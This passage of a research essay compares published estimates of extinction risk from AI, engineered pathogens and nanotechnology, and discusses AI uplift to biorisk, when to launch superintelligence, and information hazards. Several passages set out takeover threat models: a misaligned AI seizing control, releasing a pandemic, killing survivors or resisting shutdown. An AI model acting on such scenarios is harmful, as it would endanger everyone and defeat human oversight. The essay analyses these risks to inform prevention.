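Respondents thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as superintelligent AI to kill a million people, but they thought AI was two and a half times as likely to cause extinction. The median estimates for AI are the same for a billion deaths and for extinction, as though respondents expected a superintelligence that killed a billion people to go on to kill everyone else.

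Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant that the respondent saw no risk. Counting those as zeros would have lowered the medians. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total probability when a question lists the ways something could happen separately. The survey listed nanotechnology twice, once for weapons and once for accidents.

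Respondents also disagreed about what to do. Some suggested cutting off funding for nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people developed them first.

### Where Ord put nanotechnology

Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6, and AI accounts for more than half of that. He gave nanotechnology no figure of its own. According to the essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, nanotechnology falls under "other anthropogenic risks", which Ord put at 1 in 50. That category also includes dystopias, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and the most radical scientific experiments.

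Nanotechnology's share of the risk is therefore at most 2%, which places it below engineered pandemics. If the five risks in the category had equal shares, nanotechnology's would be 0.4%, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. The essay tentatively suggests that dystopias and nanotechnology may account for much of the category, because Ord must have thought that at least one of the five was far more dangerous than nuclear war.

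In 2008, by contrast, nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for first place. Nobody has put the same questions to the same kind of people twice, so the difference doesn't show that experts changed their minds, though the lack of progress towards an assembler would have given them a reason to. The 2008 figure is the median answer at a conference, and the 2020 figure is one man's judgement about a broader kind of catastrophe.

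Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. That would put the risk from AI between about 3% and 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%. These ranges overlap, which leaves some doubt about which risk is greater. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that a margin of three times is too narrow for a subject like this, and that the estimates could plausibly be off by ten times or more.

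The essay also points out that "unaligned AI" could mean several things. Ord wrote mostly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentioned the threats of a gradual handover of power and deliberate misuse. If he left those out of his 1 in 10 estimate, his figure for AI as a whole would be higher.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that would be resolved within months. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Each team then merged with one of the other kind. Finally, participants read what other teams had written and could revise their forecasts again.

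Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. He treats its forecasts of biological catastrophes as the gold standard, but adds that they could still be wrong.

Accurate forecasts of extinction are hard to reward because nobody would survive to receive the reward. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who did so most accurately earned the highest scores. This encourages people to think carefully about other views, but the scores only measure how well they predict their peers' opinions.

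The best performers on this measure were also the least worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar suggests not reading too much into this pattern, because superforecasters are a small social group who often discuss forecasts with one another, and they scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters.

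### What the two groups disagreed about

The superforecasters and the experts still disagreed widely when the tournament ended. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much after four months of discussion, despite prizes for good arguments. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

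Superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about the chance of human extinction from pathogens than about the chance of a smaller biological catastrophe. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Experts gave 10.25%, which is less than three times as high. For extinction from pathogens of all kinds, superforecasters gave 0.012% and experts gave 1.01%, which is more than 80 times as high.

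The experts' figure comes from a small group. The tournament had 14 specialists in biological risk, eight of them graduate students. Only seven completed the final survey, which included the extinction question. The organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, and Williams thinks the specialists were probably more worried than most people in biosecurity. Even so, every group in the tournament thought pathogens were less likely to cause extinction than either AI or nuclear war.

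Part of the disagreement about AI was over whether anyone would build a sufficiently advanced system. In a follow-up survey meant to set this question aside, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters put the risk at 1% and AI experts at 6%. The same people had earlier put the risk of extinction caused by AI at 0.225% and 2%, respectively.

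The superforecasters' apparent fourfold increase is hard to interpret because the follow-up question asked about human extinction without mentioning a cause. In the main tournament, they had already put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1%, so some of the increase may come from including other dangers. It is clearer that the groups disagreed about more than timing, because their estimates still differed by a factor of six when they assumed the same technology.

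The superforecasters also disagreed with Ord, but only about some risks. He gave nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing existential catastrophe, and they gave it a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. For natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, his figure was 0.01% and theirs was 0.0043%. But his figure for AI was 26 times theirs, and his figure for engineered pathogens was 330 times theirs. His broader definition could explain much of the difference for AI. It explains less of the difference for pathogens, unless he thought a pandemic was far more likely to cause a permanent collapse than to kill everyone.

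### The extinction share

Here, a cause's extinction share means the estimated risk of extinction from it divided by the estimated risk of a global catastrophe from it. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The first five rows use the superforecasters' medians.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
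| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. On these figures, a government trying to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths could reasonably put nuclear war first, while one that cared only about extinction would put AI first. Similarly, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, but in the survey after the tournament they gave nuclear war the largest share of a hypothetical $50 billion, to be spent in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

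The teams' written reasons help explain the shares. One team argued that a single fully isolated, uncontacted tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the most extreme biological weapon. Another noted that about two million people live in the Sahara. Both arguments rest on the difficulty of reaching everyone, which also applies to nuclear war.

Forecasters applied the same reasoning to AI with less confidence. Several doubted that an AI would hunt down people who could not threaten it, and one team argued that it would have no more reason to exterminate remote tribes than the world's raccoons. Others answered that an AI might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding, or cool the planet to suit its computers, and that either would kill people in remote villages without the AI having to find them.

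Only the 2008 survey gives such figures for nanotechnology. If a catastrophe means a billion deaths, about 15% of the world's population at the time, the extinction share was 100% for AI, 50% for both nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents, 20% for engineered pandemics and 10% for nuclear war. These shares are all much higher than those from 2022, but AI again ranks first, with engineered pandemics well below it. Nanotechnology ranks between them, which fits the argument that self-replicating machines could search for survivors, while a plague could not.

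An extinction share is not the probability that a catastrophe, once it happened, would kill everyone. That would require each forecaster's two answers, and the published medians can come from different people. Suppose there were only three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Second | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Third | 20% | 0.2% | 1% |
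| Median | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 10%, but none of the three believes this figure, and it is ten times the median of their own shares. The definitions are also a problem, because a hazard that made everyone sterile could end humanity over a century without killing 10% of people in any five years. The gap between 18% for AI and 1% for engineered pathogens is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference of opinion, but the gap between 2% for nuclear war and 1% for engineered pathogens may not reflect one.

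The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural hazards add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from all causes. The rest could come from dangers that the tournament did not list, including nanotechnology, but the gap could also arise because medians taken separately for each question do not have to add up to the median for the total.

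### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
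|---|---|---|
| Observed score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Observed score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Observed score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much of clean energy, and the experts were further off. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that existing trends would continue. Taking the median of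 many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Accuracy on short-term questions did not show whose long-term estimates to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. People who had done well so far were about as worried about extinction as people who had done badly, and the correlation with accuracy was close to zero for each of the long-term risks.

The errors about AI still give some reason to think that the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low. If they expected powerful systems too late, they allowed too little time for those systems to do harm before 2100. But faster progress alone might not raise their estimate to the experts' 3%, since they gave only 1% even when assuming that general intelligence would arrive by 2070. None of the resolved questions tested whether such a system would try to kill people or be able to.

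All the forecasts predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the December 2024 warning about mirror life. The low figures for engineered pathogens therefore don't reflect what biologists have since said about mirror life, which might outlast people in shelters. It would be reasonable to revise the estimates for both AI and pathogens upwards, and it isn't clear that AI's lead would grow.

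### An official assessment without a ranking

In 2022 the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered an assessment of such risks over the next 30 years. The Washington think tank AEI quotes the Act as defining existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction". This definition is narrower than Bostrom's because it leaves out permanent subjugation.

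*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND produced for the Department of Homeland Security, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics (including those from synthetic biology) and supervolcanoes. It omits nanotechnology because Congress specified these six risks in law, not because RAND examined the technology and found it harmless. The XPT had no question about nanotechnology either, so two of the most substantial exercises of recent years did not cover a risk that tied for first place in 2008.

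Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities, though they give some where there are data. They estimate that an asteroid large enough to cause global devastation strikes about once every 10 million years and that a supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years. For AI, they give no number and call the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on decisions that people have yet to make. They found little evidence about that likelihood and little rigorous modelling to use instead. They found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for judging the risk from laboratory accidents or deliberately engineered pathogens.

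The 2024 RAND summary of the worst consequences, by Willis and colleagues, differs from the forecasters' ranking. It mentions human extinction for large asteroids and for nuclear war, through severe ecological damage. For AI it mentions the disempowerment of humanity and the worsening of other risks, and for pandemics it mentions illness, death and social disruption. A year later, another RAND team, led by Michael Vermeer, concluded that nuclear war had no plausible way to cause extinction and that pathogens might. The two don't flatly contradict each other, because Willis and colleagues described what could happen in the worst case, whereas Vermeer's team tried to work out whether each risk could kill everyone. Still, a reader who took the 2024 summary as a ranking of extinction risks would put nuclear war too high.

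They judged that the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change seem to be rising over the coming decade because of what people are doing. The risk from AI also seems to be rising, but they could not say by how much.

### Objections to the numbers

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. Almost half of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. Beard and colleagues object that researchers have often gathered expert opinion badly, by quoting a famous individual or by handing out a questionnaire at a conference, where people are likely to influence one another. They do not object to using expert opinion, which other sciences also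 use when they lack data.

Calculating a risk does not prevent wide disagreement. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that influenza research would cause a pandemic, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, entirely because they used different inputs.

The estimates are also less independent than they look in a table. Ord, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Aird warns that many of the people in his database had seen one another's numbers or talked at length. The fact that several of them ranked AI first is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from strangers would be. The XPT is a better check because half of its participants were generalists. They also ranked AI first for extinction, but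 gave it a much lower probability.

Small numbers are also easy to copy wrongly. Aird records Fodor's estimate for AI as 0.05%, while Hadshar gives it as 0.0005%. The second figure looks like the first written as a fraction, with a percentage sign added by mistake. The two versions of Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for synthetic biology also differ by a factor of 100. Such errors are easy to miss because 0.05% and 0.0005% both feel like "almost none".

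Beard and colleagues argued that people should keep producing these estimates, because governments and donors have to choose between risks, and a vague ranking in someone's head is no better than an explicit one that others can criticise. They wanted more structured methods, in which experts give reasons, see each other's arguments and then revise their answers. The XPT came close to this two years later. It documented the experts' disagreements better but did little to resolve them, so the method cannot be relied on to settle the question.

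Another of their suggestions, which would be easy to adopt, is to state confidence separately from likelihood, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, does. On such a scale, the asteroid figures would have high confidence because astronomers can count the objects, while the figures for AI and engineered pathogens would have low confidence. The 0.01% estimate for nanotechnology from 2015, the table's only standalone estimate of that risk since 2008, would have the lowest confidence of all.

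## How advanced AI would change the other two risks

AI could raise or lower the risk from engineered pathogens, though surveys usually list the two as separate causes of extinction. An AI system could help people make a pathogen or release one itself, but it could also help design the vaccine. Molecular nanotechnology may depend on AI even more, since it might never be built unless AI systems work out how.

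### Where to count a pandemic designed by an AI

Hadshar reports that when the XPT's forecasters discussed how an AI might kill most people, their examples included bioweapons and nanobots. Their estimate of the risk from AI therefore includes some biological and nanotechnology risk, but nobody asked them how much.

Most people would classify an attack by a terrorist who took advice from a chatbot as a biological risk, and a plague released by a misaligned system as an AI risk. It is harder to classify a laboratory accident with an organism that nobody could have made without AI tools.

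The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 1% from AI acting without a pathogen, 0.3% from pathogens people make without AI, and 0.5% from pandemics an AI designs.

| Where the 0.5% goes | AI | Biology | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.2 points |
| Under biology | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 points |
| Under both | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.7 points |

The total risk is 1.8% in every row, but AI looks five times as dangerous as biology in the top row and only slightly more dangerous in the middle one. Moving the overlap from one risk to the other changes the gap between them by twice the size of the overlap. If the overlap were above 0.7%, moving it would also change which risk looks larger.

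The XPT's ranking of AI above engineered pathogens is fairly robust to how AI-designed pandemics are classified. Suppose the superforecasters counted all such pandemics in their 0.38% for AI and none in their 0.01% for engineered pathogens. Reclassifying them as biological would put biology first only if they made up almost half of the AI figure. For the specialists, whose medians were 3% for AI and 1.01% for engineered pathogens, about a third would be enough.

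Both ways of counting are valid. Somebody deciding whether to fund alignment research should count every death that alignment would prevent, including deaths from a plague, and somebody deciding whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA should count many of the same deaths. Adding the two totals would be a mistake because it would count those deaths twice.

A pandemic that an AI started on purpose would also be more likely to end in extinction than the same pandemic started by people, because the AI might then attack isolated survivors. The overlap with AI risk is therefore probably a larger share of the extinction risk from pathogens than of the risk from smaller epidemics.

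### How much AI adds to the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the best evidence on AI-assisted misuse, a study published in July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

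The institute then described thirteen abilities that language models might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the estimate. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If models could do this, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of such an epidemic within ten years would be 14%, compared with 3% at the baseline rate. The generalists gave similar answers.

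Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%. An expert told to imagine a model this good by 2026 might also have imagined rapid progress in other kinds of AI, so the fivefold increase can't be attributed to the test score alone. Experts may also have expected a model that passed the test to be more useful in a real laboratory than such models have been. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, scored 43.8% on another test of laboratory troubleshooting, against 54% for human experts. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a trial with novices, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict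 Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000. If AI made every kind of engineered epidemic five times as likely, including those that cause extinction, the XPT superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from engineered pathogens would rise from 0.01% to 0.05%, still well below their figure for AI. The effect on extinction risk could be smaller, because a novice with a chatbot would most likely try to copy a known pathogen, and no known pathogen could kill everyone. AI would affect extinction risk more by helping skilled scientists who were trying to make a new pathogen.

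Experts thought that safeguards would work well. When the institute asked them to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase, if two safeguards were also in place. The first is that AI companies keep their most capable models proprietary and stop users from getting round the restrictions on them. The second is that the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The first safeguard excludes open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can copy, run and alter them.

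### What developers have said about their models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Two months later OpenAI placed ChatGPT agent in its "High" category for biology, meaning that the system might give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. By February 2026 OpenAI was routinely treating its new flagship models as "High" in biology.

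Both companies described the first of these decisions as precautions. They could no longer be confident that a novice would fail, though they had not shown that one could succeed. The companies also write their own thresholds and run many of the tests themselves, which is a reason for caution in comparing their designations. OpenAI's higher category, "Critical", is more relevant to extinction because it covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

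AI models can already design simple genomes. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had to build and test the designs to find out which ones worked, and 16 of about 300 did. These viruses cannot infect people, and their genomes have only about 5,400 letters of DNA, compared with several million in a typical bacterium. The work is still a long way from designing an organism that would spread through the human population in a chosen way.

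That testing may need fewer people in future. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several specialised biological tools to plan an experiment, run it in an automated laboratory and improve the result. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, suggests that fully automated AI-driven research may be possible within a decade. It adds that designers will have to build safeguards into such laboratories because there may be nobody present to notice a problem. Automation could also remove one of the obstacles RAND identified, an AI's dependence on people for physical work.

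### Nanotechnology and defence

AI would affect the risk from nanotechnology mainly by making it more likely that someone develops the technology. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, expected a superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing, along with most other foreseeable technologies. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of discoveries made in a decade. At that pace, the forty years of progress since Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which have not produced an assembler, would take four years. Physical experiments may not speed up as much as calculations, so this pace is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

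If only a superintelligence could design an assembler, then almost all the extinction risk from nanotechnology would also be risk from AI. Someone ranking extinction risks could then leave out nanotechnology without believing it was harmless.

AI could also strengthen the defences against both dangers. It could speed up vaccine design, look for unusual patterns in wastewater, or design the monitoring machines that Freitas proposed. But somebody would still have to manufacture the vaccines and put the machines in place, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks that if death rates change sharply when AI approaches human-level generality, they are more likely to rise than to fall. New medicines need trials and time to reach most people, whereas new weapons or a war could kill people sooner. His reasoning is about deaths in general,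 and preventing extinction might take much less defence than preventing most deaths.

### The order-of-arrival argument

It might be better for superintelligence to arrive first if it could remove the other dangers. Bostrom made this argument about nanotechnology in 2003 and developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). A safe superintelligence could help people prevent the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then still face the danger from superintelligence. The same reasoning applies to synthetic biology.

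Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and nanotechnology has a 5% chance. If superintelligence comes first, and a safe superintelligence would eliminate the danger from nanotechnology, humanity's chance of surviving is 90%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both risks, and the chance is 95% of 90%, or 85.5%. It is better for superintelligence to come first even if it is much more dangerous than nanotechnology, because on these assumptions people face its risk in either order.

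This depends on a safe superintelligence being able to remove the other dangers. To do so, it might have to watch every laboratory in the world, and governments might not agree to such surveillance. A superintelligence that imposed it by force could cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom warned that the makers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. If several countries had superintelligent systems, one safe system might be unable to stop the others from making weapons.

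The argument also treats the technologies as if they arrived one at a time. AI systems well short of superintelligence may make biological weapons easier to build. If they do, hurrying towards superintelligence would also bring forward some of the biological danger.

People who want superintelligence to arrive first don't have to want it soon, because they could get the same order by holding back the other technologies. The scientists who called for a halt to work on mirror life are trying to do this for one kind of synthetic biology.

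### Transition risks and continuing risks

The value of waiting depends on the kind of risk. Bostrom distinguished step risks, which come from moving into a new situation and are faced once, from state risks, which come from being in a situation and add up for as long as it lasts. Asteroids are a state risk, since an impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. The first superintelligence is the standard example of a step risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that there is a general reason to end a state risk as soon as possible, but no general reason to hurry or postpone a transition that carries a step risk.

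Synthetic biology and nanotechnology combine the risk of a transition with a risk that continues afterward. Learning to make a dangerous organism is a transition, but once many people can do it, each year brings another chance that one of them will. Superintelligence might be similar. Building one safe system would end the danger only if that system, or the people in charge of it, could stop anyone from building an unsafe one later.

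### Whether extra time is worth more

The order-of-arrival argument assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, but people could use a delay for safety research. In the example above, facing nanotechnology first would be better if the delay reduced the risk from superintelligence by nearly half, from 10% to below about 5.3%.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the gains and losses from delaying superintelligence by a year. It guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. Natural hazards would add 0.0001 of a point a year. Ord's estimates for all existential risks except AI come to about 7% over a century, or 0.07 of a point a year if the risk is spread evenly. On these figures, a year's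 delay would remove about 14 times as much risk as it added. It would still reduce total risk slightly if the guess about alignment research were ten times too high.

The risk may not be spread evenly over time, though. If a technology that let almost anyone cause a catastrophe were due in the 2030s, delaying superintelligence past that date would expose people to all of that technology's danger at once. The same paper calls such technologies, including synthetic biology and nanotechnology, the strongest argument for developing superintelligence sooner.

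A simple model shows how long to wait before launching a superintelligence. Let *h* be the yearly risk from everything else, and suppose that safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence at a yearly rate *g*, as a proportion of the risk that remains. If a successful launch ends all the other risks, the best time to launch is when the risk from superintelligence has fallen to *h*/(*g* + *h*). Before then, another year of research removes more risk than the delay adds. The table starts from Ord's estimate of 10% for AI.

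| Yearly risk from everything else | Rate of safety progress | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 10% a year | 0.7% | 27 years |
| 0.07% | 2% a year | 3.4% | 54 years |
| 1% | 10% a year | 9% | 1 year |
| 1% | 2% a year | 33% | None |

How long to delay superintelligence depends mostly on the yearly risk from everything else, and the answer ranges from no delay to half a century. People who disagree about the delay may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous synthetic biology and nanotechnology are, rather than about AI.

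Bostrom himself thought that risk was low. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, this is a large part of why he considered faster progress in computer hardware undesirable. The guide also gives an objection from Kenzi Amodei. There is no sign of alien civilisations among some 10²² stars, so something seems to stop life from spreading visibly through space. A superintelligence that destroyed its makers might well spread through space itself, so the obstacle is probably something else, possibly a danger that comes before superintelligence. This argument is ingenious but weak, because the obstacle could just as well lie in the past, for example if life hardly ever begins, and an AI might wipe out its makers without leaving their planet.

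Bostrom's 2026 paper is much more favourable to speed, but it covers only the interests of people now alive, nearly all of whom will die within a century if nothing changes. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and that a safe superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. Launching one immediately would then lengthen the average life even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone. An average of 40 years left corresponds to a risk of death of about 2.5% a year, some 35 times the 0.07% in the table. If *h* is 2.5%, launching at once is the best choice in the simple model even at a 10% risk.

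Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work, but most people who study extinction focus on them. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction can reject the paper's timetable while accepting its arithmetic, because ageing kills individuals without threatening the species.

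Another argument in the paper is useful whatever one thinks of future generations. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. A few months of delay at that point might be worth more than years of delay beforehand. He summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

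It requires the leading developer to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping, while its rivals catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five co-authors have proposed a more gradual approach. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their plan, published in July, would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. By the estimate above, a decade's delay would add about 0.7 percentage points of risk from everything else, so safety research would need to lower the risk from superintelligence by a little more than that to make the wait worthwhile. The reduction would need to be larger if AI made biological weapons much easier to build during that decade.

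## Why published knowledge cannot be recalled

A scientist who withholds a dangerous result can still publish it later, but once she does, nobody can take it back. Similarly, a developer who postpones launching a superintelligence can still launch it later, but may be unable to switch it off afterwards.

If a journal's editors regret publishing a paper and delete it from the journal's website, they remove only one copy. Libraries and readers who downloaded the paper still have it, and web archives may have saved the page. Readers who understood the main point don't need a copy. Other scientists may also have summarised the findings or built on them in papers that the journal doesn't control.

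The journal also cannot find out who has learned the information. When only ten people know a secret, someone can list them, ask them to keep quiet and investigate any leak. Nobody can compile such a list after publication. By contrast, a government that regretted exporting uranium could at least try to count it and buy it back.

Trying to withdraw information can even make matters worse. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) points out that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. One of his examples is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

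### The value of waiting

Waiting to publish a result can be right even when publishing at once looks worthwhile, because a withheld result can still be published later, while publication cannot be undone. Suppose a result will bring 100 units of benefit if it is harmless, but has a 1% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it will do 1,000 units of harm. Publishing today is worth 99 − 10 = 89 units on average, and never publishing is worth nothing, so a scientist who compared only these two options would publish.

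Now suppose she could wait a year while reviewers look for dangers, which would reduce the benefit of publishing by 5 units, to 95. If the reviewers are certain to find any danger that exists, she will publish only if the result is harmless, and waiting is worth 99% of 95, or about 94 units. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

The gain comes entirely from what she might learn. If the reviewers had no chance of finding anything, she would publish a year late with the same risk, and waiting would be worth only 84. On these numbers, the delay is justified only if the reviewers have at least about an even chance of spotting a dangerous result. Waiting can also be worthwhile without review if somebody uses the time to develop a vaccine or another defence.

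If the harm were a thousand times greater, the same calculation would justify waiting at a risk of about one in 100,000. This makes the argument powerful for extinction risks but also easy to abuse, because an imaginative person can find a tiny chance of disaster in almost any result in biology. Anyone who uses it should have a specific reason to suspect danger and should say in advance what would end the wait.

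Delaying publication can also do permanent harm. A scientist who withholds a paper can still publish it later, but patients may die while reviewers deliberate because they lack a treatment that depends on it.

### Recipes, ideas and attention

Bostrom distinguishes many kinds of information hazard, and four matter most here. The last column of the table follows from his definitions, though he does not state it himself.

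| Kind | What spreads | Example | Does leaving out details help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | The blueprint of a hydrogen bomb | Yes, if they are hard to work out |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, or the knowledge that something is possible | Using nuclear fission to make a bomb | Not much |
| Attention hazard | A sign that something already public is important | Experts' concern about one type of weapon | No |
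| Development hazard | Progress that gives people new abilities | Basic physics before 1945 | Rarely |

An author can publish a finding without the instructions for reproducing it. An idea is harder to withhold because it may fit in a sentence, which people can easily remember and repeat in conversation. According to Bostrom, the idea alone may be enough for a suitably prepared developer, and merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed. The next team no longer has to fear spending years on something impossible.

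Attention hazards arise because anyone who wants to do harm has a vast number of methods to choose from, and public worry about one of them narrows the search. The better defenders are at finding their own worst weakness, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. Bostrom accepts that research on existential risk could do more harm than good in this way, although he would like to believe otherwise.

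Even so, Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm. People have often restricted information to serve special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders, and that a country that is open in peacetime ends up stronger, even militarily. Bostrom also describes a "norm hazard", in which convenient exceptions weaken the habit of reporting the truth.

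A less drastic option is to put less effort into discovering certain things, because a result that nobody has found does not have to be guarded and cannot leak.

### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care, and they could not put it back in the urn, because a technology cannot be un-invented.

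Bostrom's main illustration starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had instead required only common materials that anyone could assemble. In this scenario, Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the idea further.

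Suppose he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics. Officials close university departments without being able to explain why, and unemployed physicists try to guess the reason. Some succeed and tell their friends to show off what they know. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret to prove a point. Even if the secret never leaked, scientists in other countries would discover it themselves. Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a temporary measure.

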